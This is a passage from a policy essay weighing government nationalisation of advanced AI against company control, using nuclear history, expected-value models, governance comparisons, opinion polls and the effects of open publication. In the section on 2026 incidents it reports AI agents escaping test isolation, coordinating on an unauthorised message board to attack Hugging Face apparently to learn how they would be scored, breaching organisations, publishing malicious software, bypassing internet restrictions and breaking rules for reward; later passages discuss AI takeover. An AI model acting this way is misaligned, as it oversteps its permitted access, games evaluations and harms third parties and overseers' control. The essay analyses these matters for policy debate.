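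Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for breaking air pollution rules. The two political scientists think regulators find it harder to punish another part of government, because officials can use political influence to resist a penalty and any fine comes out of public money.

These differences are fairly small and concern routine pollution rather than catastrophes. The finding about enforcement is probably more relevant to AI than the number of violations, because a regulator that hesitates to fine a town's water utility would find it far harder to shut down a project that the president considered vital to national defence.

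The American nuclear power industry offers a better test of whether the pursuit of profit makes owners careless. Around the year 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that largely covered their costs, but the new owners made money only by selling electricity in a market, and some people feared they would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest over the same period, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

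Hausman's result shows that a stronger profit motive need not harm safety, though it doesn't compare public with private ownership, because nearly all the sellers were private companies too. But a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a financial reason to prevent faults, and federal inspectors work at every plant. An AI company can keep selling a model that has a hidden fault, and no inspector has to approve its next training run. The result is therefore an argument for giving AI companies similar incentives and inspectors, not for trusting them as they are.

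The nuclear weapons programme is the closest historical parallel to a government AI project, because it was secret, urgent and driven by fear of a rival. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown estimates that the plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State and Mayak in the Soviet Union each released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over about four decades. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released around 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment, probably to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby did not learn of it until 1986.

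The weapons themselves also nearly caused a disaster. In 1961 a bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Still, no accident with an American weapon has caused a nuclear explosion, and the government added better safety devices over time.

Officials in the Manhattan Project sometimes set very strict limits on risk. Before the first atomic test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of at most three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues, who recount this episode, fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10 percent. The scientists could calculate the danger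 using known physics, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance of losing control of an AI.

Hanford's record is a warning about secrecy and haste more than about public ownership. The government owned the plant, but DuPont and then General Electric ran it under contract, much as Aschenbrenner imagines companies working for a government AI project. No private weapons programme existed for comparison, and one under the same pressure to produce plutonium might have polluted just as much.

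### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Recent evidence about AI companies is more direct, and some of it reflects badly on them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored.

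Anthropic disclosed similar failures later that month. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

A government project might have prevented some of this. These tests went wrong because the isolation failed, and intelligence agencies have long experience of running computers with no internet connection. But government bodies can have incidents too. Rendall and colleagues cite a July report from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, alongside the reports on OpenAI as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain a reward.

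The companies did slow down afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety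 tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition always prevents companies from stopping. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused only after their systems had caused trouble, and each decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Pausing may also have hurt them less than usual because both had problems at the same time. The August pauses lasted weeks, while a serious fault in a more advanced system might take many months to fix.

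In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in the racing model behaves in much the same way when every team knows the others' capabilities, since how safely it acts depends on the size of its lead. A merger would remove American competitors from that calculation, and a law that made them all pause together could do the same. But a national project could still refuse to pause if it lacked a significant lead over China.

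The July attack also shows how outsiders can expose a developer's mistakes. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR published detailed reports within six weeks. If a secret government project had caused a similar accident on its own network, no independent victim could have reported it, and the public might have waited as long to learn of it as Hanford's neighbours did.

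## Who would control the AI, and how much it matters

A government project could make AI safer and still leave people worse off if its leaders used the AI to serve themselves. Bostrom suggested that the value of nationalisation may depend on who would control AI without it. Applying that idea means comparing both how likely each possible controller is to lose control of the AI and what each would do with it if it kept control.

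### Weighing safety against the controller

Let *r* be the chance that a controller loses control of its AI and causes a catastrophe, and let *v* be the value of the future if that doesn't happen, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 1. The expected value of leaving AI with that controller is (1 − *r*) × *v*. Nationalising is better if this figure is higher for the government than for whoever would otherwise control the AI.

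The numbers in this example are invented to show how the comparison works. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the future would be worth 0.70 if it succeeded. Its score is 0.8 × 0.70, or 0.56. If a government project has only a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, its score is 0.9 × *v*, where *v* is what the future would be worth if the government succeeded. The government scores higher if *v* is above about 0.62, so it could use AI somewhat less well than the company and still be the better choice.

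The government's *v* depends on whether it stays accountable. Suppose an accountable government would produce a future worth 0.8, but a small group might capture the government and produce one worth 0.2. If *q* is the chance of capture, *v* averages 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which is above 0.62 only if *q* is below about 30 percent.

The table shows how the answer changes with the government's risk of catastrophe, while the company's stays at 20 percent.

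| Government's risk of catastrophe | Its *v* must exceed | Chance of capture must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 30% |
| 20% | 0.70 | 17% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.80 | No chance is low enough |

If nationalising does not lower the risk, it is worthwhile only if the government would rule better than the company, and the highest acceptable chance of capture falls from 30 to 17 percent. If nationalising provokes a race with China that raises the risk to 30 percent, even a government certain to stay accountable would only do as well as the company.

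A small group could capture a company too. With the same values of 0.8 and 0.2, the company's score of 0.70 corresponds to a one in six chance that its leaders use the AI to make themselves rulers. If the risks of catastrophe are equal, the better choice between government and company is the one less likely to fall under a few people's control.

A small improvement in safety matters much more if AI is very hard to control. If the chance of catastrophe were 90 percent under the company and 80 percent under the government, the government would be twice as likely to avoid one, and nationalising would be the better choice unless the government's chance of capture was above 75 percent. If the chances of catastrophe were 2 percent and 1 percent, that limit would fall to about 18 percent. Two people with the same low opinion of the government could therefore disagree about nationalisation because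 one is more afraid of losing control of AI.

The comparison also changes if regulation can make the company safer. If it cut the company's risk from 20 to 12 percent, the government's acceptable chance of capture would fall from 30 to 19 percent.

The formula simplifies by treating safety and good government as separate. Someone who plans to seize power has a reason to skip the checks that might expose him, so a controller with a low *v* may well have a high *r* too.

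### Who would be in charge otherwise

If a government does not plan to take over advanced AI, the company that leads today may still not end up controlling it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an unfinished research note, expects that if a private company were about to build AGI first, its government would intervene anyway, in haste and without involving other countries. If so, the government would be choosing between a planned takeover and a rushed one.

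In the example, suppose the company has a 60 percent chance of staying in charge, which scores 0.56. A rushed takeover has a 30 percent chance and scores 0.40, and a rival state winning the race has a 10 percent chance and scores 0.20. The weighted average is about 0.48. A planned government project with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would score higher than that even if its chance of capture were as high as 45 percent.

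This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants power can claim that somebody worse would otherwise have it. A government can point to China, and a founder can point to the government or another founder. The claim deserves most suspicion when the person making it would gain the power, and when the takeover would make the feared alternative more likely, as it might by prompting China to race.

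The fear of a rival state also assumes that one's own government would remain much better than the rival. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, questioned this in June 2026, warning that nationalisation could leave the United States with "a [Chinese Communist Party]-style social credit system" even if it beat China (Fortune, 2026).

### The candidates compared

Three facts about a controller help predict how it would behave: who can remove it, who has a right to know what it is doing, and whose interests it is supposed to serve.

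| Controller | Who can remove it | Who must know about its work | Whose interests count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and board of a company | Whoever chooses the directors | Investors, if the company is listed, and regulators where the law requires it | Shareholders, and the public to some extent at a public benefit corporation |
| US president | Voters every four years, or Congress by impeachment | Congress, but sometimes only a few of its members | Americans |
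| US Congress | Voters, every two or six years | The public, except about secret matters | Americans |
| Military or intelligence service | The president, who can dismiss its chiefs | The president and certain committees of Congress | The state's security |
| China's leadership | Senior members of the Communist Party | Nobody outside the Party | China, as the Party sees its interests |
| International body | Member governments, as its treaty allows | Member governments | Citizens of member countries, and others if the treaty includes them |

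The leading companies differ in how the people who control them can be removed. Anthropic's founders can dissolve the trust that can appoint most of the company's directors, if enough shareholders agree. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has chosen the directors of the business since a reorganisation in October 2025, but the two boards began with nearly the same members, who were therefore largely overseeing themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the company's votes, so shareholders cannot replace him unless he agrees.

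Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back after most of the staff threatened to leave.

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell outsiders more. Bostrom lists disclosure rules, closer scrutiny and whistleblower protections among the reasons AI companies had preferred to stay private. Although these burden the founders, they help anyone who wants to know what the companies are doing.

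Even where founders don't hold the votes, ordinary shareholders have little influence, because much of the power belongs to fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected politicians, since investors choose who will vote on their behalf. But an investor with a thousand times more money has a thousand times more influence over that choice, which is not true of a voter in an election.

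Forethought considers a scenario in which an intelligence explosion makes the first AGI project so powerful that it becomes, in effect, a world government. It argues that a company would be badly suited to that role, because company boards were not designed to restrain political power and nobody has tested whether they can. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make him an autocrat. If it obeyed the board, he might still outwit the directors, reach a deal with them or ignore them. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would be in charge of the world.

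The same note concedes that a company is the candidate least likely to gain such power, because its government can monitor it and use the army to stop it. A government project answers to no higher authority, although other countries might threaten war or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. Forethought's argument for government control therefore mainly concerns the case in which the company's government has already failed to restrain it.

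An American president answers to voters but is hard to remove between elections. Removal after impeachment requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted a president. Congress would be much harder for one person to capture because hundreds of members would have to agree, but for the same reason it could not decide every week whether to continue a training run. It would have to delegate such decisions, as the Sanders bill would do by creating a commission, and keep control through laws and funding.

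A military or intelligence service could keep secrets well and act quickly, but it would be harder for outsiders to observe than any other American controller. Its officers would also have a duty to obey the president, so putting the armed forces in charge would be close to putting the president in charge.

China's leader faces even less restraint. China abolished its two-term presidential limit in 2018, and its citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out. This matters to everyone, but people outside both countries would have no vote in an American project either, so for them the comparison between the two governments depends on how each treats foreigners.

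An international body could give more people a say. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, because if one member became authoritarian the others could oppose it. The coalition would weight votes, since otherwise about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It would fix the weights so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, and governments would then negotiate a new one with help from advanced AI.

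Forethought is less keen to include every country. It argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it only about tenfold. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

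The survey gives some reason to worry about a worldwide vote. The multiplication is less convincing, because it measures how far each step is from autocracy and is little guide to fairness. Billions of people would still live under a government they had not chosen. Forethought's answer is to promise them large benefits and respect for their countries' independence.

### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

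The Manhattan Project shows how a democracy can lose oversight of its own weapons programme without a coup. It cost about $2 billion, yet Bostrom notes from histories of the project that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and even they learned very little about it.

In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was leading a committee that investigated waste in military spending when he asked about a large, unexplained plant at Hanford, Washington, which was part of the secret atomic bomb project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson said he himself was one of only two or three people who knew all about it, and Truman agreed to stop asking. In 1944, Stimson and his colleagues briefed a few leaders of each chamber, who then helped get the money through Congress without telling other members what it was for.

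As vice-president from January 1945, Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb. He received his first full briefing on 25 April, 13 days after President Roosevelt's death made him president. The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima that August.

Voters could have removed Roosevelt, who was in charge of the Manhattan Project, in the November 1944 election, but they could not judge him on the project because they did not know about it. The power to dismiss a leader gives voters much less control if he can keep his most important decision secret until after the vote.

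Congress has stronger rights to be informed today. The Defense Department must report its most secret programmes to the committees that oversee and fund the armed forces, but for some programmes the defence secretary may inform only the committees' leading members. A secret AI project could therefore comply with the law while informing roughly as many legislators as Stimson did.

In 1946 Congress regained some control over atomic energy by putting it under a civilian commission and creating a joint committee to supervise the commission. It could do this because the president, even with the bomb, still depended on Congress for money and laws. If an AI replaced soldiers and officials, Congress might not have time to regain control.

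### Would there be enough for everyone?

Some writers think who controls advanced AI matters less than it seems, because the technology could create so much wealth that even a small share would satisfy anyone.

Bostrom gives the most extreme version of this argument. In his example, superintelligence lets people settle other galaxies, and one owner ends up with 1,000 of them. A slightly generous owner who gave away 0.1 percent would be giving away a whole galaxy. If that galaxy had 100 billion stars, each of 8 billion people would get about 12, which Bostrom rounds down to ten solar systems. He thinks at least one of the current large investors in AI is probably that generous. A government could achieve much the same by spending a fraction of 1 percent of national income on foreign aid.

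The argument depends on diminishing returns. Someone who has nothing gains far more from a house, food and medical care than someone who already owns a solar system gains from a second. Bostrom had already observed in a note to his 2016 paper that, on some views of self-interest, getting some share of the future's resources matters far more than getting a large one.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument, half in jest, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. Because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, Alexander concludes that even if a few oligarchs owned everything, the least an ordinary person would end up with is a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

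A more modest version of the argument does not depend on galaxies. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates how rich American billionaires would have to become for 1 percent of their wealth to give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Their wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold, or double 16 times. This would take four years if it doubled every three months during an intelligence explosion, and more than 350 years at an ordinary growth rate of 3 percent a year.

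People who expect the control problem to be extremely hard sometimes accept a very selfish controller. If one company were much more likely than any government to keep its AI under control, they would rather it succeed and keep 99 percent of everything than have a fairer owner lose control.

In the numerical example, suppose a captured government or company would produce a future worth 0.7 instead of 0.2, because even a selfish ruler would leave people rich. The government project would then be the better choice even if a small group was certain to capture it, because it has half the company's risk of catastrophe.

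Bostrom himself doubts that people should rely on such abundance. The resources might be smaller than they appear, for example because other civilisations also claim them or because the universe is a simulation. States, charities and generous individuals might behave differently after such a great change. Many people also want things that wealth cannot supply to everyone, such as being richer or more powerful than a rival. Even if there would be plenty for all, governments might not believe it in time and might take desperate steps to secure a larger share. For that last reason, he thinks shares in an AI company, which people can see and count, could reassure them more than a promise of future generosity.

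A small share of resources may also be less satisfying than it sounds. If resources are finite and people can live for as long as they have energy, someone left with 1 percent might live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. People disagree sharply about whether that is a terrible loss or a difference too remote to matter.

### Why a rich ruler could still be a bad one

A ruler who shares wealth can stop at any time. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights may not survive superintelligence, and that expecting people to trade AI shares for planets shows a failure of imagination. Someone has to enforce ownership of a planet, and in this future that would be whoever controlled the AI.

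Alexander's essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which ordinary people depend less on generosity. Elections would still matter if the AIs obeyed the government instead of the companies that made them, or if power were spread too widely for anyone to overthrow the government. Voters who oppose wealth taxes today might support them if the alternative were living under immortal, unemployed plutocrats. This argument still relies on abundance, but the outcome again depends on who controls the AI.

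Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's studies of concentrated power, is more worried about cruelty. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would probably be less bad than a human one. He calls the work a rough note and is not very confident in it.

He argues that people vary greatly in how kind they are, and that those willing to seize power for themselves are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. A human ruler might also enjoy hurting people or want revenge on old enemies. Developers can train an AI to be kind and can watch its behaviour more closely than anyone can watch a person's. An AI with strange goals might waste most of the future's potential, but it would have little reason to torment anyone.

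Davidson also gives reasons why an AI takeover could be worse than a human one. An AI that seized power would have escaped its makers' control, which suggests that other parts of its training had failed. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and could pursue things of almost no value to people. He also concedes that abundance might make a dictator behave better, because many ruthless people hurt others to get ahead, and someone who already ruled the world would have less need to.

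One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled in an online reply that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has seen an AI ruler or a human ruler with obedient AI. Some past dictators were extremely cruel despite having more wealth than they could ever need, which is evidence against the idea that abundance alone makes a ruler kind. But those dictators also feared being overthrown, and a ruler with obedient AI might not.

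In the example, if a captured future were worse than catastrophe, with a value of −0.5 for either a government or a company, the highest acceptable chance of government capture would fall from 30 to about 22 percent. If Davidson is right about AI, the catastrophe might be worth more than 0. Valuing an AI takeover at 0.3, and keeping a captured government at 0.2, would lower the limit from 30 to 24 percent, because avoiding the takeover would be worth less.

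How long a ruler holds power matters as much as how he rules. Dictators have always died, and their successors have sometimes been better. A ruler whose AI enforced his wishes after his death, or kept him alive, could make his mistakes permanent. Even a kind ruler would deny later generations the chance to correct them. A future in which everyone is comfortable but nobody can change the government is much better than extinction. How much worse it is than a free society depends on how highly one values self-government.

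### Judging an office instead of its holder

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a government AGI project that started in 2027 would pass to another president within about two years. People often judge nationalisation by the current president, but supporters who trust him with AGI might not trust his successor, and opponents might change their minds under a president they thought was better.

Surveys suggest that many Americans judge the government's ability to regulate AI by who holds office. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, after Trump had returned to office, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. The federal government's legal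 powers changed much less than public opinion over this period.

A power that lasts through many presidents is also riskier than one that lasts through a single term. If each four-year term carried a 5 percent chance that a president would use the AI to stay in power permanently, the cumulative risk would pass 30 percent, the limit in the original example, after seven terms, or 28 years. Companies have the same problem because founders retire, shares change hands, and a trust that appoints careful directors today may appoint less careful ones later.

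It is therefore safer to ask what the rules would allow a bad leader to do. By this test, a commission like the one in the Sanders bill is a better model than the president's golden share in US Steel, if the courts uphold the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

The individuals in charge would matter more if AI improved very fast. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. If the decisive period lasted three months, an election would fall within it only by chance, and the character of one president or chief executive could determine the outcome. Institutions would still have influenced who that person was and who could refuse their orders.

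Institutions can also change while their rules stay the same. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could gradually weaken people's influence over the state. As AI replaces human work, governments and companies depend less on people, and votes and consumer choices may have less effect on what they do. An accountable government could thus become a poor controller of AI even if nobody seized or captured it. The same could happen to a company or an international body, so this risk doesn't favour any particular owner, but it is a reason to review any arrangement regularly.

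### Whom the public trusts

Most polls ask who should regulate AI, and few ask who should own or build it. The polls show broad distrust of both government and companies.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February and found that 67 percent had "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. 59 percent said the same about companies developing and using it responsibly. Regulating AI is a different task from developing and using it, so the result does not show that people would rather have companies in charge.

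Answers to other poll questions are less favourable to the companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 percent of voters now consider large technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35 percent in 2019. The share who consider big government the greater threat fell from 58 to 47 percent.

Voters do not agree on who should take over the job. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025 that asked who should oversee AI:

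- 28 percent chose the technology industry.
- 26 percent chose state governments.
- 24 percent chose Congress.
- 11 percent chose the president.
- About 10 percent thought nobody should regulate it.

Survey answers about who should control AI depend heavily on the choices offered. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 people in February and March whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should take the lead on regulating AI, without mentioning the industry, Congress or the president. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were not sure. A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together.

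Trust in the present administration is lower still. In January, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked about 1,800 people how much they trusted "the Trump Administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public". Of these, 36 percent answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 55 percent answered not a lot or not at all. In the same poll, 54 percent thought the administration was too close to the technology companies. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC had a similar result. It found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

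The partisan divide is clearest among Trump's strongest supporters. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly, but 57 percent of MAGA supporters had confidence in it.

Public ownership is more popular than these figures might suggest. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their shares to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). People may want a share of the profits without wanting officials to run the companies. The question described the policy in the Sanders bill, which would give the public some of the profits and officials some control, so the result doesn't measure support for each separately.

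Opinion abroad matters because an American project would affect people everywhere. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that, in the typical country surveyed, 37 percent had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the European Union.

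People trusted their own governments most to regulate AI. In a typical country, 55 percent did so, but the share ranged from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. If one country controlled AGI, most of the world would therefore have to rely on a government it trusts less than its own.

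## Open technical information and the risk of expropriation

What an AI company has published may affect how likely a government is to take it over. Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities (what a system can do and what its developer expects next) might make nationalisation more likely, because officials could see exactly when and where to step in. He thought that openness about technical details (methods, code or weights) might make it less likely, because a government would find less proprietary material to take, and developers in many countries would be working from the same material, out of any one state's reach. He added that a habit of publishing might make researchers more hostile to control by governments or companies.

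The leading American developers publish test results for models whose weights they keep secret. By Bostrom's reasoning, this makes a takeover more likely, since officials can see that a developer has something valuable and that nobody else has a copy. Publishing the weights has mixed effects. It gives others a copy, but it also lets them test the model and learn what it can do, though not what its developer is working on next.

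Bostrom offered both claims tentatively and without data. When he wrote, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research at conferences, so a government that seized one of their laboratories might have gained little beyond what it could already read.

### What would be left to take

A government might seize a company's AI to use it or to stop others from using it. Once a model's weights are public, officials can use it without seizing anything, and seizing it would no longer stop others from using it. But a company owns much more than its published models, and a government might still want to seize the rest.

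| Asset | What a government would gain by taking it after publication |
|---|---|
| Weights of a published model | Almost nothing, since anyone can download them |
| Published code and training methods | Almost nothing |
| Weights of an unreleased model | As much as before |
| Chips and data centres | As much as before, and possibly more |
| Staff | Their skill and unwritten know-how, if they stay |
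| Private data and customer accounts | As much as before |

Publication could make chips more valuable because, as Bostrom pointed out, developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose a company publishes everything and the government then seizes its 100,000 chips. A rival with 10,000 chips has the same model but can run only a tenth as many copies, and will take much longer to train the next one. Publication therefore gives a company little protection against expropriation if computing power is the bottleneck, and much more if the bottleneck is ideas.

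Even running a published model can be expensive. In the Interconnects conversation *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2, estimated that a very large one might need 80 servers costing $100,000 a day. He thought weights mattered less and less without the tools around them and people who knew how to combine the two.

Experts disagree about how much of a bottleneck chips are. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that demand for the text and code that models produce appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which suggests chips are scarce.

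Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues instead that expensive training runs no longer keep competitors out. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 with a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure leaves out the research and failed experiments before the final run, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend.

### Who finds the last idea

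Bostrom used a small mathematical model to show how publication changes the relative odds of large and small developers. He called the model too simple to be realistic, but it makes the mechanism clear.

Suppose building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A researcher working alone for *y* years has a chance *p* = 1 − *e*^(−*ry*) of finding a particular idea, and *p*^*k* of finding them all. A group of *n* researchers who share their findings has a chance *q* = 1 − *e*^(−*rny*) of finding each idea, and *q*^*k* of finding them all. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

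If *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members, *p* is about 9.5 percent and *q* about 63 percent. The group's advantage is a factor of about 6.6 when one idea is missing and about 293 when three are. The table also shows the chance that at least one of ten people succeeds if they work separately.

| Ideas still missing | One person alone | Group of ten | Group's advantage over one person | At least one of ten people working separately |
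|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 | 0.9% |

A large laboratory's advantage comes from combining discoveries. If other people have published all the ideas but one, ten researchers working separately are together exactly as likely to produce the AI as a laboratory of ten. A government that seized the laboratory would then control only half of the total chance of success. If three ideas were missing, it would control nearly all of it.

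This supports Bostrom's claim that openness makes AI harder for a government to seize, but it also means that almost anyone could end up controlling it. He warned that if chips were plentiful and a single discovery set off an intelligence explosion, openness would make it more likely that a small group took control of the future. People who favour publication because they distrust the state would have to accept that risk.

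The numbers depend heavily on how much time the researchers have. If *ry* is 1 instead of 0.1, because the work lasts ten times as long, the group's advantage with three ideas missing falls from 293 to about 4. The model also assumes that anyone can test an idea. If testing the last missing idea takes a billion-dollar training run, a lone researcher has almost no chance of showing that it works, however much others have published.

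### How far behind open models are

The capability gap between open and closed models roughly measures what a government would gain by seizing a leading developer's released models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

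The gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months and about 7 points. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found a similar lag, with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5, was still well ahead, scoring 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

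The gap varies between tests. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Lambert that he sometimes thought American models were further ahead than the scores showed, especially at writing code. More recently, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

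If four months is about right, a government that seized a company for its released models would soon find similar ones available to everyone. Four months could still be decisive during an intelligence explosion, and a company's unreleased models may be further ahead.

The figures also support Bostrom's point about distribution across countries. Many of the strongest open models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The US government could take over every American laboratory without gaining control over those developers or the copies of their models that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 2 million of them and has recorded 1.7 billion downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

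There is much less evidence that a company protects itself by publishing, because the leading American developers rarely publish their best work. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. Epoch scores the open model at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Anyone who seized OpenAI that week would still have gained a model that nobody else had.

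### When officials can see what a model can do

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the clearest recent test of Bostrom's claim about capabilities. Officials intervened after learning that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, so knowledge of the model's capabilities led directly to government control. But they learned of the fault from another company, and restricted access to the models without trying to take ownership of Anthropic.

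Information had prompted the government to impose the restrictions, and further information of the same kind then helped to end them. The Commerce Department withdrew them after evaluating the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Some disclosure is now compulsory. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training computation passes, or is going to pass, a set threshold. Amodei wants to go further and require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety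 tests before release.

Governments learn from rules like these where the most powerful models are, which probably makes some intervention more likely. The rules could also make a full takeover less likely, because officials who receive regular test results can order a specific fix. If they know nothing until a crisis, they may feel they have to seize the company. Ball complains that American officials do not take advanced AI seriously enough, and worries that they will act rashly once it frightens them.

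The effect also depends on who receives the information. A confidential report to a regulator gives the government advance knowledge that the public lacks. Publishing the report gives legislators, journalists and foreign governments the same knowledge. This makes a quiet takeover harder, but it may also lead a rival state to conclude that it is falling behind and needs to hurry.

### Open weights as insurance against the state

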